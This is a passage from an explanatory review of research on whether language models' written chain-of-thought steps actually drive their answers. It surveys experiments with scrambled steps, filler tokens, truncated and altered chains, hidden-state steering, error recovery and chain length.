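The scrambled steps are harder to interpret. With 10% of sentences scrambled, no solution passed the checking program, yet accuracy was as high as with correct steps. But scrambling only reorders the names and values, and the later sentences stay intact. A strict checker would reject such a solution even if it contained most of the useful intermediate results. As more sentences were scrambled, accuracy on long problems collapsed.

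In this setting, readable and relevant steps account for most of the success on long problems, even though correct answers sometimes follow invalid steps. The maze result shows this isn't true of every task. Each study used small models trained on a single kind of problem, so neither shows how a large commercial model uses its steps.

### Dots in place of steps

Replacing the steps with filler, such as a row of dots, separates content from computation more directly. Filler gives the model more positions at which to compute, but no intermediate results to read back. Dots didn't help when Wei and colleagues tried them in 2022. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues also found no gain on eight multiple-choice tasks with a 175-billion-parameter model. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) then showed that, with suitable training, transformers can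 learn to use filler on problems whose parts can be worked out in parallel.

Some recent models benefit from filler text without special training. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* describes tests in which models had to answer math problems immediately, with or without filler such as the numbers from 1 to 300. On 907 fairly easy competition problems, filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45.2% to 51.0%. Dots, meaningless Latin text and repeating the question five times all worked about as well as counting.

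With written reasoning, the same model scored 90.6%, so filler provided only about an eighth of the gain. The effect of filler also varies between models. On generated arithmetic problems, it raised Opus 4.5 from 46.8% to 58.7%, made no clear difference to GPT-5.2 or DeepSeek V3, and lowered Gemini 3 Pro from 53.2% to 31.8%.

*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) examines the internal states of DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 while they process filler. On four kinds of task, a decoding method recovered the intermediate values from these states with 82–94% accuracy. When the researchers moved the stored states at the filler positions from one question to another, the answers moved with them. The models were therefore doing relevant work that did not appear in the text. But these tasks split cleanly into parts, and DeepSeek V3's lack of improvement on arithmetic suggests that the ability doesn't extend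 to every task.

### Cutting and altering the chain

Lanham and colleagues also cut chains short and made the model answer from what was left. On two sets of school science questions and one of elementary science facts, the model gave the same answer with no chain as with the full chain more than 90% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, the chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time. CoT also helped most on AQuA, raising accuracy from 28% to 43%.

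However, answers can depend on the steps without being more accurate. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, the chain affected the answer more than on any other task except AQuA, but CoT raised accuracy by only one point. On HellaSwag, where the model chooses how a text continues, the chain often changed the answer, and CoT lowered accuracy from 71% to 66%.

In reasoning models, the early part of the chain seems to matter most. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut the chains of three such models after every sentence and recorded the model's answer and confidence at each cut. They kept only chains that had made a difference, excluding questions the model could already answer correctly without one. Confidence in the final answer usually jumped at a single sentence. The jump came after 13–23% of the chain in Gemma 4 and after 43–68% in gpt-oss-20b.

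They then changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's chains on AIME 2025, each by at most five. The model kept its answer in 61% of cases when they altered 20% of the numbers before the jump, compared with 95% when they altered 20% of those after it. With half the numbers altered, the figures were 27% and 72%. The comparison is a little uneven, because the model could still read the intact early part when the later numbers were wrong, but had no later part to read when the early numbers were wrong. Still, it is good evidence that the answer depends on the early steps.

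Scalena and colleagues call the steps after the jump "epiphenomenal", meaning that they have no effect on the answer. This is partly true by definition. The jump is the point where the model reaches its *final* answer, so any check that overturned an earlier answer must come before it, and the checks that come after it are the ones that found nothing to change. Someone who adds up a bill twice and gets the same total couldn't have known beforehand that the second sum would make no difference. In a good proportion of gpt-oss-20b's chains, the model did settle confidently on one answer and later replace it.

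In other studies too, the end of a chain is often dispensable. In *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), removing the last segment saved 26.8% of the tokens and lowered accuracy only from 92.8% to 92.6%. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025), keeping the first three quarters of the chain preserved almost all of the accuracy, but keeping only the first quarter lost more than half of the correct answers.

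A wrong conclusion in a chain can do more harm than a missing one. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) finds that when researchers insert a wrong final value into a chain, models often copy it. The answer then depends only on the chain's last line. A model that was using the earlier steps should have detected that the value conflicted with them.

### A shortcut built with the answer key

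*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* seems at first to show that models don't need to write the steps to reach the same answers. Changing a single internal state before the model began its answer raised Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on 25 tasks from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% for CoT. Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy rose from 52% to 86%, compared with 77% for CoT.

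A hidden state is the list of numbers that a layer produces at one position in the text, and it can be pictured as an arrow with a length and a direction. The researchers built a new direction for each question:

1. The model answers the question with CoT, and the researchers save the hidden state at every token of the chain.
2. They insert each saved state, one at a time, in place of the last state of the direct prompt, and let the model answer.
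3. They compare each answer with the correct one. States that lead to the correct answer are "recovering" and the others are "failed". In Llama, 17% were recovering.
4. They average each group and subtract half of the failed average from the recovering average.
5. They rotate the last state of the direct prompt to point in the resulting direction, and the model answers once more.

The method needs both a chain of thought and the correct answer to begin. The gain disappeared when the researchers averaged the directions over a whole task (46% in Llama and 50% in Qwen), and also when they trained a program to predict the direction from the direct prompt alone.

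Using the correct answer matters most on questions with few options. If the model wrongly answers "false" to a true-or-false question, any state that makes it answer "true" counts as a recovery, even if that state has nothing to do with solving the problem. On true-or-false logic expressions, the new directions raised Llama's accuracy from 58% to 100%. Pointing the state towards the failed average lowered accuracy to 7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Some of those runs may have given no readable answer, but the simplest explanation is that the directions partly encode which answer to give.

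Luck can't explain the results on GSM8K, where the answer can be any number. Llama's accuracy there rose from 9% to 86%, about the same as with CoT. But it also wrote 39 tokens on average, including short calculations such as 21 + 50 = 71, so it was no longer answering directly. On multi-step arithmetic it wrote 55 tokens. Qwen did worse with the rotated state than with CoT on both tasks, and also when tracking five or seven objects as people swap them.

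The comparison between 85% and 69% is therefore unfair, since CoT had no access to the correct answers. The study shows that a small model can often reach the right answer with far fewer words than it normally writes, but not that it could have found its way to the answer without the chain, or that it can do without intermediate results when a problem needs them.

### Recovering from errors

One thing that written steps allow is going back to correct a mistake. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, compared reasoning models with ordinary ones, all with 3 to 9 billion parameters. GPT-4o read 15,282 of their answers and labelled the behaviours and errors in each. The researchers then calculated a recovery rate, the share of answers that were correct despite containing at least one error:

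| Benchmark | Reasoning models | Ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 40.8% | 17.8% |
| VisualPuzzles (picture puzzles) | 23.0% | 8.4% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 16.8% | 6.3% |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 45.9% | 47.5% |
| LogiQA2 (logical arguments) | 11.1% | 24.5% |

On MATH-500, VisualPuzzles and MMLU-Pro, recovering from errors seems to explain much of the reasoning models' advantage. On MathVista, they did better because they made fewer errors in the first place. On LogiQA2, the ordinary models scored higher overall, 58.4% to 54.1%, and took more shortcuts that happened to work.

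The name "recovery rate" overstates what the metric measures, because the list of errors includes lucky guesses (correct answers with wrong reasoning), and these all automatically count as recoveries. GPT-4o also had the correct answer while labelling the steps, which may have influenced its labels.

A smaller experiment gives better evidence that corrections help. The researchers had Qwen3-4B answer each of 250 MATH-500 problems eight times and compared attempts at the same problem, so differences in difficulty between problems can't explain the results. With reasoning on, attempts that contained a self-correction were right 27 percentage points more often than those that didn't. In the ordinary version of the model, the difference was 8 points. Expressing doubt made almost no difference in the reasoning model, so the correction itself seems to matter. But the researchers didn't add or remove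 corrections themselves, and an attempt that was already going well may have been more likely to include a successful one.

### Are longer chains less accurate?

Longer chains often go with lower accuracy, as they did in the questions about other people's beliefs, but harder questions can cause both. Suppose a model writes 500 tokens on easy questions and gets 95% right, and writes 2,000 tokens on hard ones and gets 40% right. If it would get only 10% of the hard questions right with 500 tokens, shortening those chains would lower its accuracy.

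Comparing several attempts at the same question removes this problem but leaves another, because a model that goes wrong and has to start again writes more. Scalena and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b's chains on MATH-500 were more than twice as long when the model had first settled on a different answer (688 tokens against 306).

A longer chain of thought doesn't always mean a harder problem. Valmeekam and colleagues compared the length of their maze model's steps with the number of operations that the search algorithm needed. The rank correlation was 0.98 on the kind of maze the model had trained on, but 0.02 on another kind. A long chain on an unfamiliar problem may just mean that the model is failing to make progress.

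To find out whether a chain's length itself does harm, researchers have to vary it. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* cut chains short and found that some wrong answers became right, with more corrected as the cuts got deeper. This suggests that the later steps had led the model to the wrong answer on those questions. But wrong answers can't get worse, so these corrections have to be weighed against the correct answers lost. Cutting chains to a quarter of their length lost many correct answers. The evidence supports stopping somewhat earlier on many questions, but not a general rule that shorter is better.

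### Which gains look like reasoning

The case for attributing a gain to reasoning is strongest when changing an intermediate result changes the answer and a correct intermediate result leads to the correct answer. The early steps of gpt-oss-20b meet the first condition on competition problems, and the word-problem models trained on correct steps come close to meeting the second. Successful self-correction also supports attributing a gain to reasoning, because the model has to use what it wrote earlier to improve on it.

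When filler text improves accuracy, the model may be reasoning internally, but the gain can't be attributed to what the text says. The hidden-state study only slightly weakens the case for written steps, because its shortcut starts from those steps and an answer key. The results with invalid worked examples weaken it even less, since the model did not follow the bad logic and wrote valid steps of its own. The maze models are the strongest evidence against equating a useful chain with a sound argument, because their steps raised accuracy about eightfold while describing the wrong maze.
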